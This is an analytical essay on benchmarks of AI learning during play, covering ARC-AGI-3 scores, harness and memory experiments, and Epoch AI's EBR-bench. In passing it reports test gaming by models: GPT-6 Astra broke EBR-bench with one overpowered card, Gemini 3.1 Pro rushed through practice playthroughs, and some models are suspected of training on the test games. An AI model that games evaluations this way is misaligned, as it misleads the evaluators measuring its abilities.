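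Ordinary people do much worse on the RHAE scale. OpenAI estimated from the published gameplay logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public set. This is not surprising given the formula. Someone who gives up halfway scores zero on the levels with the most weight, and the baseline comes only from people who finished. Even among finishers, about half need more actions than the median on any given level, which lowers their scores, and squaring lowers them further.

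A person with an RHAE of 100% therefore finishes everything and is at least as quick as the typical finisher throughout. OpenAI had a reason to look for a lower human figure, since it was explaining its own model's poor results. Still, its estimate is more useful than the slogan for comparing a model with an ordinary person. The average tester would probably score below 48% on the semi-private set, because those games are harder for people too.

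### From below 1% to 81%

At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score on the semi-private set, 0.50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%. In a game with six levels, the tutorial carries 1/21 of the total weight, so an agent that completed only the tutorial of every such game at human pace would score 4.8%, about ten times Opus 4.6's score. The models mostly failed the tutorials or wasted many moves on them.

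Scores changed little with the next releases. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. Opus 4.8 then set a record of 1.5%, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3, Score*. Scores began to climb quickly in July. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported 30.16% for Opus 5, about two weeks after GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%.

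The latest figures come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the results that the ARC Prize foundation released on December 4. The report also gives scores for two of the models under the Provider Adapter harness. These match the foundation's own list, *Results*, which gives some reason to trust the report's Standard scores. The dates below come from that list, except those for the first two models.

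| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard harness, semi-private set |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Between March and July | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 9 | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 24 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2 | 62.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 13 | 49.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 9 | 81.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 17 | 70.3% |

The best score rose from 0.5% to 81.2% in about eight months. Since September, three models have clearly passed OpenAI's estimate for the average tester, on harder games than those used for the estimate. Fable 5.2's 81.2% is an average, so the model could have finished every level with about 11% more actions than the baseline, or matched the baseline in four out of five games and completely failed the rest.

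Part of the steepness comes from the formula. A model scores 40% if it finishes three of five levels at human pace and 100% if it finishes all five. If a model that understands a game can usually finish all its remaining levels, a moderate improvement in understanding will produce a large jump in RHAE.

ARC Prize also changed the test conditions during the year. Around the time of Opus 4.8, it reworded the standard prompt to explicitly invite models to carry information forward, which may have helped every later model do the thing that matters most for learning. ARC Prize tested Opus 5 only at its "High" effort setting because time was short, so more thinking might have raised its score. Some of the jump may also reflect training on similar games, a suspicion The Decoder covered in *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* when Opus 5 came out.

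How long a model thinks also has a large effect. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six effort settings under the same harness:

| Reasoning effort | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | $26,098 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 |
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 |

Astra's score more than triples from low to max effort, with the same weights and the same notes available. RHAE can't show whether the extra reasoning improved the model's moves directly or the lessons it drew from them. At low effort, Astra would have ranked below Opus 5, and a reader of the leaderboard might have concluded that progress had stalled.

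Oddly, Astra did twice as well with no reasoning as with a little. This may be because a model without private reasoning thinks in its visible reply, which the Standard harness keeps, while a model that reasons privately loses that reasoning every turn. This is a guess, but it fits what OpenAI found when it looked into GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores.

The best models have improved rapidly on ARC-AGI-3, but some new ones still score below 3%. ARC Prize lists Inkling 2 Small, which Thinking Machines released in November, at 2.55%. The same model scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, the earlier tests built from static puzzles with worked examples. Claude Haiku 5.5 shows a similar gap, with 89.0% on ARC-AGI-1, 61.3% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.82% on ARC-AGI-3. Inferring a rule from examples someone else chose is evidently not enough for these games, where the agent has to produce its own examples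 by acting. But the older tests have had longer to influence training, so the gap may overstate the difference in difficulty.

### The offline competition

ARC Prize also runs a competition in which teams submit complete systems that play the fully private games offline. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won in 2026 with a score of 72.56%. The $700,000 Grand Prize for ARC-AGI-3 remains unclaimed.

Tufa Labs' entry, The Duck, was leading in June, when ARC Prize (2026) described it. It ran Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model small enough for a team to run on its own hardware. The harness turned the board into Python variables, and the model played by writing and running code. The model could view the board as an image or as text, and zoom into regions. When the history became too long, the harness deleted the oldest messages. Tufa Labs found that hand-made tools made the model perform worse, and that the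 gains came from better base models and the use of images.

It is unclear whether the winning system's weights stayed frozen. ARC Prize's description of the June entry doesn't mention weight updates, but the team had until the autumn to change the entry, and the team's earlier winner, StochasticGoose, used a network trained by reinforcement learning. Faisal credits the 2026 results in general to symbolic reasoning and "test-time adaptation", but that term can mean either test-time training or test-time compute, so it doesn't settle the question.

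For this reason, the 72.56% isn't evidence about frozen models. It also isn't comparable with Fable 5.2's 81.2%, because the two systems played different games and Tufa Labs built its system for this contest. It does show that a system that runs offline can now do well at hidden-rule games.

### Does carrying a rule to the next level count as learning?

In a hypothetical game, pressing a switch opens the door of the same colour. Level 1 has one switch and one door. Level 4 has several of each, and the human baseline is 30 actions. An agent that remembers the rule can plan its route at once, while one that has forgotten it has to press switches and watch what happens. If this adds 20 actions to the baseline 30, the agent's score for the level falls to (30/50)², or 36%.

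The first agent plays level 4 better because of what it found in level 1, which is within-run learning. RHAE rewards this learning fairly directly, because the human baseline for level 4 comes from people who had already played levels 1 to 3. An agent that had to rediscover the rules on every level would struggle to match that baseline.

A high score on late levels is still only indirect evidence of learning, because the agent might have guessed the rule from the look of the board without needing level 1. The Decoder describes a case from a different set of puzzle games, in which Opus 5 stated one game's hidden rules before making its first move. That game used common mechanics. ARC Prize worked hard to avoid those in ARC-AGI-3, but no designer can know everything in a model's training data.

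Measuring learning gain would separate the two explanations. A tester could start one copy of a model at level 1 and a fresh copy at level 4, then compare how many actions each needs on level 4. If the experienced copy needs 30 and the fresh one 50, the earlier levels saved 20 actions. If both need 30, the model has shown good inference but no benefit from experience. RHAE doesn't include this comparison because every run begins at level 1.

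I think remembering how a switch works counts as learning, although one could also object that it is too small an achievement to call that. Much of what a new employee learns in the first week is of the same kind, such as which form goes where and what happens if you press the wrong button. But people finish these games in about eight minutes, and what an agent discovers in one game is of little use in the next. The agent also finds a rule and then uses it, rather than improving gradually like someone practising the piano. The games therefore leave open whether a model can get better at something when it already knows all the rules and lacks only skill.

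The role of memory is the easiest part of this to test. If the scores depend on what a model remembers from earlier levels, they should change when a tester alters what the same model can remember.

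## Experiments that keep the model and change its memory

One model may outscore another because it knew more beforehand, reasons better or learns more from play. Two runs of the same frozen model can't differ in prior knowledge, because the weights are identical. If the tester also holds constant the games, the reasoning effort and the action limit, and changes only what the model can remember, any reliable difference in score must come from the change in memory.

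In this comparison, both copies of the model start the game fresh, and one loses more of what it finds along the way. Learning gain instead compares a practised model with an unpractised one. If a model learned nothing useful during play, losing the record would barely affect its performance, so a large drop suggests that it was relying on earlier discoveries. This inference is uncertain because a record also preserves plans, and an agent that forgets which door it was heading for will play badly even if it has nothing left to discover. Most of these experiments also change something besides memory.

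### Two settings that tripled a score

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games under the official setup, which discarded the model's private reasoning and eventually the oldest messages. In July 2026, OpenAI rebuilt the harness on its Responses API, the interface it recommends to developers. The new version kept the model's reasoning and used compaction instead of deleting old messages. Sol's score rose to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many output tokens.

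The saving in tokens helps to explain the higher score. Sol reasoned less before each action because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch on every turn. Sol now solved all six levels of one game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had solved any level beyond the first.

OpenAI describes improvements from both settings but gives scores only for the two together, so the 25 points can't be divided between them. Compaction may also help by keeping the context window less full, apart from any effect on memory. Under the old method the window was nearly full for much of each game, and OpenAI says a fuller window can slightly impair performance.

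OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning available, so discarding that reasoning leaves Sol with less memory and also puts it in a situation it wasn't trained for. The 25-point loss therefore measures how much Sol depends on the kind of memory it was trained with. A model trained to write everything important into its visible replies might lose much less.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3% on the public games with Claude Opus 5's 30.2% on the semi-private games, which are harder. *VISTA* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used ARC Prize's game-by-game results to calculate that Opus 5 scored 40.68% on the public games under the official setup, slightly more than Sol scored with its better memory.

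### GPT-6 Astra with and without its own reasoning

In September ARC Prize ran a larger version of the comparison. It tested GPT-6 Astra on the 55 semi-private games at six levels of reasoning effort, using both the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter, which adds retained reasoning and compaction.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference in points | Cost with Provider Adapter |
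|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $23,457 |

The Standard scores vary by 45 points, while the Provider Adapter scores vary by 3.2, which is less than two games at about 1.8 points per game. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

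The flat column suggests that much of the extra thinking under the Standard harness went into re-deriving what the model had already worked out. An agent that keeps its conclusions needs to think less on each later move. But the flatness is also partly a ceiling effect. Once every setting scores close to 100%, the games can't show whether more thinking still helps. Harder games might well bring the differences back.

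Retained reasoning can't easily explain the 61.5-point rise in score in the bottom row, because that model does no private reasoning and so has none to retain. Compaction may account for most of the rise, or some other difference between the two harnesses may, but ARC Prize's results don't separate these explanations. The row is at least a reason not to attribute the whole improvement to the model's private reasoning.

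Better memory also saved money. At high effort, the Provider Adapter run cost less than half as much as the Standard run, which scored 45 points lower. On the 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved under both harnesses, ARC Prize found that the Provider Adapter runs were about 3.66 times faster and used 49% fewer tokens. Astra could solve these even with poor memory, so they are weak evidence of the savings on the hardest games.

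Faisal reports the same pattern in two later models. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the Standard harness and 100% with the Provider Adapter. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% and 97.5%, so the effect is probably not specific to OpenAI's models. The harness also changes the gap between the two models, from 20.5 points with the Standard harness to 2.5 with the Provider Adapter.

Mixing the two columns can make progress look faster than it was. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, presented the 99.9% as saturating the test. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, then compared that figure with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Under the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. That is still a gain of 55 points between two models released about two months apart, and it is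 larger than the 36 points Astra gained at maximum effort from the change of harness.

### A complete log and the code to search it

The Provider Adapter is hard to study because the provider decides what to keep, and ARC Prize can't read the retained reasoning. Fox and colleagues' method, PRO-LONG, stores its memory in an ordinary text file. The method won first place in the paper track of the 2026 ARC Prize competition.

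PRO-LONG builds on a standard coding agent, such as Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code, which can read and write files and run programs. On each turn the agent studies the game and submits a list of up to 20 actions. The harness carries them out and calls the agent again, up to a limit of 500 actions per game. PRO-LONG adds a log, and the harness appends an entry to it after every action. Each entry records the action and its number, the level, the attempt, the score, the agent's short statement of its plan and the resulting board. Nothing summarises or deletes these entries.

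Some logs reached 320,000 lines, far too many to read on every turn, so the agent searches them. For example, it can look for every score change to find the moves that finished a level. In the invented game with the purple bar, it could find every click on the cell at (39,4) and check whether the bar shrank by one cell each time.

The agent can also use the log to test a theory of the whole game:

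1. It writes a program that takes a board and an action and predicts the next board.
2. It runs the program on the actions in the log and compares each prediction with the board that actually followed.
3. Where they differ, it revises the rule and runs the comparison again.
4. Once the predictions match, it can search for a winning route inside the program, without spending any actions in the game.

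Fox and colleagues show Claude Fable 5 doing the first three steps on the seventh level of one game. Their instructions were only about 30 lines long and didn't ask for a simulator.

In this process the agent can use a board from turn 20 to correct a rule it thought of on turn 200. A summary written on turn 100 would probably have left that board out.

### What the log adds

The comparison agent used the same model and tools, and could save its own notes and programs. It received the current board on each turn but had no automatic log. Adding the log raised scores on the public games by 15.7 to 21.0 percentage points across GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5. This is better evidence about memory than OpenAI's test, because the comparison agent still worked in a familiar setting and had a fair chance to keep its own records.

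The two agents also differed in their instructions and in how they received the current board. When Fox and colleagues let the agent without a log fetch the board through a tool instead of reading it in the prompt, its score with GPT-5.5 rose by 3.0 points. That would reduce the log's advantage for this model from about 17 points to about 14.

They then removed parts of the system one at a time, again with GPT-5.5:

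| Memory and tools | Score on the public games |
|---|---|
| Complete log, file reading only | 23.1% |
| Complete log, reading and text search | 27.2% |
| Complete log, reading, search and Python | 38.3% |
| Complete log, all tools including writing and editing files | 41.2% |
| Complete log, all tools, agent's own files erased after every call | 40.7% |
| No log, all tools | 24.0% |
| No log, all tools, agent's own files erased after every call | 19.9% |

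An agent that had a complete log but could only read files scored about 24%, as did an agent with every tool but no log. An agent with both scored 41.2%. The tools let the model search the log and run code on past boards, so the log and the tools are each of limited use without the other.

Notes mattered much less. The agent with the log scored 2.9 points lower without tools for writing and editing files, and 0.5 points lower when its files were erased after every call, a difference well within the margin of error. The agent without a log spent 59% of its tool calls managing its files, but they were still a poor substitute for the log. It lost about four points when they were erased. The Standard harness depends on the model's skill at taking notes, since the model has to decide what to write down before it knows what it will need.

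When the log kept only the last 25 actions, scores were between those with the full log and those with no log. This suggests that the benefit came partly from the record of older events, not just from having recent boards in a convenient file.

The size of the context window made little difference to the agent with the log, since it could look up what was no longer in its context. When Fox and colleagues lowered the point at which compaction begins from 244,000 tokens to 64,000, this agent scored 44.3%, slightly more than before but within the margin of error. The scores of the agent without the log fell steadily as the threshold was lowered.

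If the log works by supporting learning, it should help most in games where the current board doesn't reveal the rules. The results for individual games mostly fit this prediction. Both agents did well on sb26 and cd82, where a player can work out most of the puzzle from the board. In m0r0, where the agent moves two blocks through a maze, the agent with the log wrote a simulator, added to it as later levels introduced new rules, and found routes of more than 50 actions. It scored 100% on all five attempts, while the agent without a log averaged 34.2%.

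Scores still depend heavily on chance. GPT-5.5 with the log averaged 41.2% on a single attempt, but 60.1% when Fox and colleagues counted the best of five attempts at each game. Even with the same memory, the model may discover a rule on one attempt and miss it on another. The attempts were independent, so the higher score doesn't reflect practice.

### When a harness changes more than memory

Han and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also kept GPT-5.6 Sol fixed and improved its harness in stages. Each row below includes the changes in the rows above it.

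| Change to the harness | Score on the public games |
|---|---|
| Official setup, with boards as text | 13.33% |
| Boards as images | 47.32% |
| Higher limits on actions and time | 51.66% |
| One continuous conversation, with compaction | 65.82% |
| Two files for notes | 70.05% |
| Every past image stored, with a tool to reopen and enlarge it | 94.10% |
| A tool to read exact pixel values | 99.00% |

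The largest single jump, 34 points, came from showing the model pictures instead of rows of characters. This seems to conflict with ARC Prize's view that the format of the boards was not what held models back, but when Han and colleagues put text boards back into the finished harness, performance stayed about the same. Pictures seem to have helped a great deal when memory was poor and hardly at all when it was good.

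One possible reason is that images use fewer tokens. A board takes about 4,000 tokens as text and about 308 as an image, so the same context window can hold roughly 13 times as many boards when they are shown as images. If the official setup kept old messages longer when they contained images, switching to images also gave the model more memory. Han and colleagues didn't test this directly.

Letting the model reopen any earlier frame produced the second-largest gain, 24 points. Notes added only about four points, as one would expect from the PRO-LONG results. These figures depend on the order in which Han and colleagues made the changes, and notes might have added more if introduced before the continuous conversation.

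Keeping the model fixed doesn't fully solve the problem of contamination. GPT-5.6 Sol came out after the public games, and Han and colleagues acknowledge that its training data may have included them. The model would have had the same memorised knowledge in every row of the table, but a better harness could make that knowledge easier to use.

NVIDIA (2026) made a similar claim for AVO, a coding agent with persistent memory, tools and a supervisor that can step in when progress stalls. It said AVO raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%, but the 30% is from the semi-private games and the 100% is from the public ones. The model's own score on the public games was 40.68%, so the gain is 59 points instead of 70. That is still large, but memory, tools and supervision all changed at once, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of memory in particular.

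### The dispute over the harness

These experiments made the choice of harness part of an argument about what ARC-AGI-3 should measure. ARC Prize wanted the same minimal harness for every model. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that a harness can contain a great deal of human intelligence. Designers who know the games can raise the score by building in strategies and choosing the right tools, without making the model any better at other new tasks. People solve the games on first contact without a briefing or external tools, and ARC Prize expects a truly general system to do the same.

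ARC Prize hired researchers to build general harnesses around three public games, and it took the uneven results on the rest of the public set as proof that such harnesses don't carry over. Its main evidence was an early trial in which the Duke harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on tr87 from zero to nearly full marks but made no difference on bp35.

The example doesn't quite support that conclusion, because tr87 was not one of the three games the researchers had worked with. The harness carried over to at least one unfamiliar game, though unreliably. Later results weaken the argument further. PRO-LONG helped three models from two companies across the public set, and Han and colleagues used their harness with little change on two other collections of games, where it beat simpler setups running the same model. ARC Prize's general worry about tailoring is better supported. PRO-LONG's prompt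 includes the information that a higher score means the agent has cleared a level, and that most games have a step limit or timer, which a first-time player would have to find out. Both agents in Fox and colleagues' comparison had these hints, so the comparison is fair, but the absolute scores benefit from them.

OpenAI replied that no harness is neutral, because a test always measures the model together with choices about settings and prompts. It said that discarding reasoning matched neither how it trains its models nor how customers use them, and it recommended testing with the settings it uses in its own products. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but its argument is good. The people in ARC Prize's tests could remember their thoughts from earlier moves, even though they had no notepad.

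François Chollet accepted much of this. According to The Decoder, he ruled out harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" or containing knowledge of its format. He considered general API settings fair if the company hadn't developed them for ARC-AGI-3 and every customer could use them. He granted that using different settings for different companies creates a parity problem, but thought this acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost. The Decoder read this as a concession that the original test had put OpenAI at a disadvantage.

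By September ARC Prize had decided to publish both scores. The Standard harness compares models under identical conditions and tests whether they can choose what to write down. The Provider Adapter comes closer to what a customer would get. Its score is better evidence of how well a frozen model can learn during a task, because a low Standard score may only mean that the model took poor notes. With the Standard harness, however, outsiders can read everything the model carries forward, which is a clear advantage for research.

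*ARC-AGI-3* had predicted that the distinction would blur as companies built the best ideas from outside harnesses into their own products. Its example was step-by-step reasoning, which began in outside harnesses and later became part of OpenAI's o1. If companies build in searchable logs too, Chollet's rule would count them as fair, even though the method itself would not have changed.

### Whether the model or the system learns

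The model's weights never change during a run, so any improvement is in the system as a whole. In this sense, NVIDIA is right to credit the system and not the model alone. ARC Prize likewise describes results obtained with PRO-LONG as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

In PRO-LONG, the harness does very little of the reasoning. It copies each board into a file and runs the actions it receives. The model decides what to look for, detects when a prediction has failed and works out a better rule. A weaker model with the same file should therefore learn less, and the available results suggest that it does. In Han and colleagues' harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.00% and GLM-5.3 Flash, an openly available model, scored 66.93%. Both models used the same harness, so it can't explain the difference, but some of the gap may reflect what each model could do before learning anything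 from the games.

So it is reasonable to say that the system can learn and that the model supplies most of that ability. A model's score under one harness is therefore a poor guide to the most it can learn. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% in July, and by October Han and colleagues had raised its score on the same 25 games to 99% without changing its weights.

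## Experiments in which models play the same game repeatedly

The memory experiments on ARC-AGI-3 scored each model on its first encounter with a game, so they did not measure how much a model improves with practice. The most direct way to measure this is to have a model play the same game many times and compare it with a copy that has had no practice. Epoch AI does this in EBR-bench, which is built on the board game Earthborne Rangers. Fox and colleagues ran a related experiment in which agents played NetHack five times in a row.

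### How EBR-bench works

Earthborne Rangers is a card game about exploring a wilderness. The player travels between locations on a map, deals with animals and obstacles, and completes missions. A full campaign covers 20 to 25 in-game days, and EBR-bench uses the first five. An experienced person takes two to four hours to play those five days once, and may need dozens of playthroughs to master the game. The game involves very little spatial reasoning, so a model that reads images badly isn't at much of a disadvantage.

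A model can achieve up to 21 objectives, which are a mix of missions, rewards and notable story events. It doesn't receive a list of them and has to find out what counts. Practice can therefore help, because a model that discovers an objective by chance in its third playthrough can aim for it in its ninth.

The prompt contains a short version of the rules. The model can also look up cards, view the map, open the full rulebook, and read and edit a folder of notes. Most models now compact their history when it reaches 250,000 tokens, which happens several times per playthrough. A model can therefore carry a lesson from the second playthrough to the ninth only through its notes or a chain of summaries.

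A standard run has ten playthroughs. The model is told from the start that only the last two count, and its score is the better of those two. The unpractised copy in the comparison run plays only twice and is also scored on its better game. Taking the better of two games raises both copies' scores through luck, so most of the effect cancels when Epoch AI subtracts one score from the other.

### Flat scores in July 2026

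Epoch AI published its first results on July 1. It gave GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro either 10 or 30 playthroughs and counted the last fifth towards the score. It saw very little sign of improvement, even over 30 playthroughs. The models stayed far below the 20 objectives that one experienced human player had achieved. However, Epoch AI guessed that new players would score between 0 and 8 on their first attempt, mostly towards the lower end, and it expected the models to beat many of them.

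The objectives alone don't explain what the models failed to learn. A rule called fatigue, the game's version of damage, is more informative. Fatigue removes cards from the top of the player's deck, and the in-game day ends when the deck is empty. The player also needs those cards to act, so fatigue costs health, time and resources all at once. Epoch AI's figures fit a simple formula:

R = 24 / (1 + f)

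Here R is the number of rounds in a day, f is the average fatigue per round, and 24 is the number of cards in the deck. The 1 presumably stands for a card the player draws each round.

| Player | Fatigue per round | Rounds per day | Rounds in five days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced human | 0.6 | 15 | 75 |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | 7.7 | 39 |
| Random play | 3.5 | 5.3 | 27 |

The models had about half as many rounds as the expert. They often pursued an objective while a hostile creature was still active, instead of dealing with the creature first. If a model had learned from this and cut its fatigue to 1.1 per round, it would have gained about 18 rounds over the five days. The models' tactics did not improve with repeated play, even though the lesson doesn't seem especially hard to learn, since the game shows the loss every round.

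Models also explored too little when they chose their decks. A player picks one of four backgrounds, one of four specialties and one of two roles, which makes 32 basic types of deck. Epoch AI estimates that the strongest deck might allow twice the score of the weakest. Practice games carried no penalty, so a sensible player would try several types. Each model instead used its most-used type in 50% to 100% of its practice games. Some repetition is reasonable because it teaches a player how to use a deck, but a model that never tries a second type can't discover that the first was weak.

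Newer models were no better at this. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.1 tried four to five times as many decks as Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 still outscored Opus 4.1, so trying more decks is evidently not enough to win objectives. In some of its long runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro wasted part of its practice by ending playthroughs 21 to 24 as quickly as possible to reach the ones that counted.

To test whether poor notes were the problem, Epoch AI gave the models a strategy guide containing all the advice one experienced player could think of. Scores rose by only 2 to 3.5 objectives out of 21. The models made limited use even of good notes written by someone else, so bad note-taking couldn't be the whole problem. Paglieri and colleagues found a similar gap in NetHack, where models knew a rule but did not act on it.

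Later that month Epoch AI replaced the guide with one that recommended a specific deck and listed the steps to take. The new guide had a larger effect. The models apparently followed explicit instructions better than they applied general advice, which suggests that the form of a note matters as well as its accuracy. To use accurate but general advice such as "Avoid fatigue", a model still has to recognise when it applies.

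### What the auditors objected to

Epoch AI hired Generality Labs, which audits AI tests, to review the first version of EBR-bench. In July, the auditors praised the game as rich and well constructed, but concluded that, as a test of learning, EBR-bench "frustrates and weakens itself through under-eliciting", meaning that the setup probably failed to bring out what the models could do. They saw agents fill their notes with irrelevant anecdotes instead of long-term strategies, and leave contradictions in place.

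Epoch AI adopted some of the proposals and explained in October why it had rejected others:

| Auditors' proposal | Epoch AI's response |
|---|---|
| Switch off notes or compaction to see what each contributes | Used the comparison run with two playthroughs instead |
| Allow many more playthroughs | Tried 18, then stopped |
| Make agents reorganise their notes regularly | Declined, because keeping notes in order is part of what it wants to measure |
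| Warn agents before compaction, and align it with breaks in the game | Declined, because coping with compaction is also part of the test |
| Use the same compaction method for every model | Declined, so as to test models as customers would use them |

The comparison run only partly addresses the first proposal, because it can show that practice helped but not whether the model improved because of its notes or its summaries. Epoch AI judged that switching off both would be impractical, since models compact their context several times per playthrough. A less drastic test would let a model play all ten games but empty its notes folder after each one. Fox and colleagues did something similar on ARC-AGI-3 when they erased their agents' files after every call.

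The refusals are defensible, because a model shouldn't get help with its memory in a test of whether it can manage that memory itself. But they make low scores harder to interpret, since a model that learns nothing under these conditions may be unable to learn from play or may just keep bad notes. Epoch AI accepts this and says that EBR-bench probably doesn't measure the most that models could learn.

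The null result for longer runs has a similar limitation. Eighteen playthroughs allow 16 practice games instead of eight, and Epoch AI found that the extra practice had little effect. This is unsurprising for a model that learned nothing from the first eight games. Longer runs would be more informative for a model that does improve over eight games, because they could show whether it keeps improving or levels off. Epoch AI dropped the longer runs as a standard experiment on September 22, partly because of their cost, so it will not routinely test newer models this way.

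Compaction affected scores as much as the auditors had feared. In August, Epoch AI compared compacting at 250,000 tokens with compacting at about 90% of each model's context window. At 250,000 tokens, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher and Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower. Out of 21 objectives, those differences equal about 2.8 and 2.5 objectives. Changing the threshold could therefore move a score by more than half the largest learning gain that Epoch AI has since reported.

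### Learning gains by October

At the time of the audit, the models' learning gains were either negative or indistinguishable from zero. A negative gain can be due to chance, but a model can also play worse after practice if it relies on misleading notes.

By October the results were different. In one experimental setting, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two, while other frontier models gained between two and three. Five objectives are nearly a quarter of the maximum score, and more than the July models gained from the first expert guide. Epoch AI also observed that more capable models now took better notes, though it called the improvement over time modest.

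These are the clearest measurements so far of frozen models improving through practice at a long game. The gain of five may be too high, because Epoch AI tests models in several settings, and the largest of several noisy results is usually an overestimate. Epoch AI also halved the number of runs in its larger experiments, from ten to five, which makes each gain less certain. The gains of two to three are smaller but better supported, because more than one model achieved them.

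Since September, Epoch AI has also run a version in which a lead agent can direct up to four subagents, each playing its own game, because single agents kept repeating the same strategies. A lead agent can still learn from the reports it collects, but any improvement would be the team's rather than a single agent's.

Before these results, frozen models had shown some ability to learn from experience. Asawa and colleagues report positive average gains, between 0.19 and 0.24, for the three highest-scoring systems on their leaderboard. Those systems ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which are older than GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, two of the models that showed no improvement at Earthborne Rangers. The leaderboard covers 301 shorter tasks in six sequences, and the tasks in each sequence share something an agent can learn, such as an opponent's strategy. The length of the game and the state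 of the notes may therefore explain the flat scores in July better than a complete inability to learn does.

*StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) offers weaker evidence that models learn from practice. It gave each model an hour to write a program that plays the computer game StarCraft. The best predictor of a model's score was how many practice games it played against the seven strongest rival programs. Models may have learned from these games, but a more capable model may also have got a working program sooner and so had more time to practise. The test didn't include a copy of each model that played no practice games, so we can't tell from the correlation which explanation is right.

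### The card that Epoch AI banned

Scores on EBR-bench jumped when GPT-6 Astra came out in September. Astra scored perfectly on more than half of its attempts, according to *Benjamin Ou*, the Epoch AI staff page of one of the test's creators. It did so by exploiting one very powerful card, which let it skip much of the game, including managing fatigue and travelling efficiently. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, called this a creative way to break the benchmark.

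Earlier models had used the same card but gained much less from it. The best participant in Epoch AI's human study had also used it, so Astra's approach was legitimate. Epoch AI nevertheless removed the card from the game and all the reference material on September 22, because it wanted to measure learning across the whole game and not whether a model could find "one weird trick".

Banning the card was justified, although it looks a little like changing the test because a model had passed it. Once a model scores 21 out of 21 without practice, its learning gain can only be zero, however well it learns. Epoch AI built EBR-bench to measure learning, and with the card in play it would soon have stopped doing so.

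Whether the trick was an example of learning depends on when Astra found it. If it noticed the card's potential while reading the card text before its first game, the success came from reasoning. If it first used the card casually, saw what happened and then built a deck around it, that was impressive learning within the run. Either could produce a perfect final score. The comparison run could help distinguish them, because a model that needed practice to find the trick would do much worse with only two playthroughs.

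To check whether the ban makes older scores unfair, Epoch AI also ran several other frontier or near-frontier models with and without the card, and found no significant change in their scores. It then replaced the published results of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 with results under the ban, and kept the existing results for the other older models. Astra's published score also comes from a run without the card.

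### How the models compare with people

Since Astra's release, Epoch AI has observed frontier models that score above the median human on average and occasionally match the best. In July, it had offered human players a bonus for reaching 10 objectives, which it labelled "better than AI".

The human figures come from a study that ran from July 15 to August 15. Epoch AI recruited 15 people from the personal and professional networks of the test's creators, whose experience with the game varied. It paid them $30 an hour for up to 60 hours, plus a bonus of 25% for a score of at least 10 or 50% for a score of at least 15. Two dropped out early. The others played through a text interface that ran on the same game engine as the models' version and gave them nearly the same information. Like the models, they had up to ten playthroughs, of which the last two counted, but they could finish sooner if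 they declared it in advance.

The median of 13 scores is the seventh highest, so replacing a few volunteers could shift it noticeably. But these people had a chance to practise, and the bonuses gave them a reason to try hard, so beating their median is harder than beating someone new to the game.

The powerful card was banned after the study ended, so the models' current scores come from a game without it. The human players could use the card, and the best of them did, which puts the models at a disadvantage against that player. The ban probably matters less for comparisons with the median player, unless several other participants also relied on the card.

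A model can pass the median human without learning the way that human did if it starts out playing better. Models improved quickly at other card games over the same period. Chen (2026) reports in *AI systems are improving rapidly at Slay the Spire and its sequel* that frontier models went within months from barely winning Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of the time at its easiest setting. Some of the improvement at Earthborne Rangers may likewise come from models that play cards better from the first game.

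Comparing people's learning gains with models' would answer this, but Epoch AI measured the two differently. It also stopped publishing charts of these gains in September and now analyses those experiments internally. The public charts still show scores, so outsiders can more easily see that models have become better at the game than how much practice helps them.

### Five NetHack games in a row

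Fox and colleagues tested whether a frozen model can learn from its character's deaths. They had an agent play five games of NetHack in a row, which they called a lifetime. The agent could take up to 20,000 actions in each game. When the character died, the harness started a new game and prompted the agent to use what it had learned to avoid repeating mistakes.

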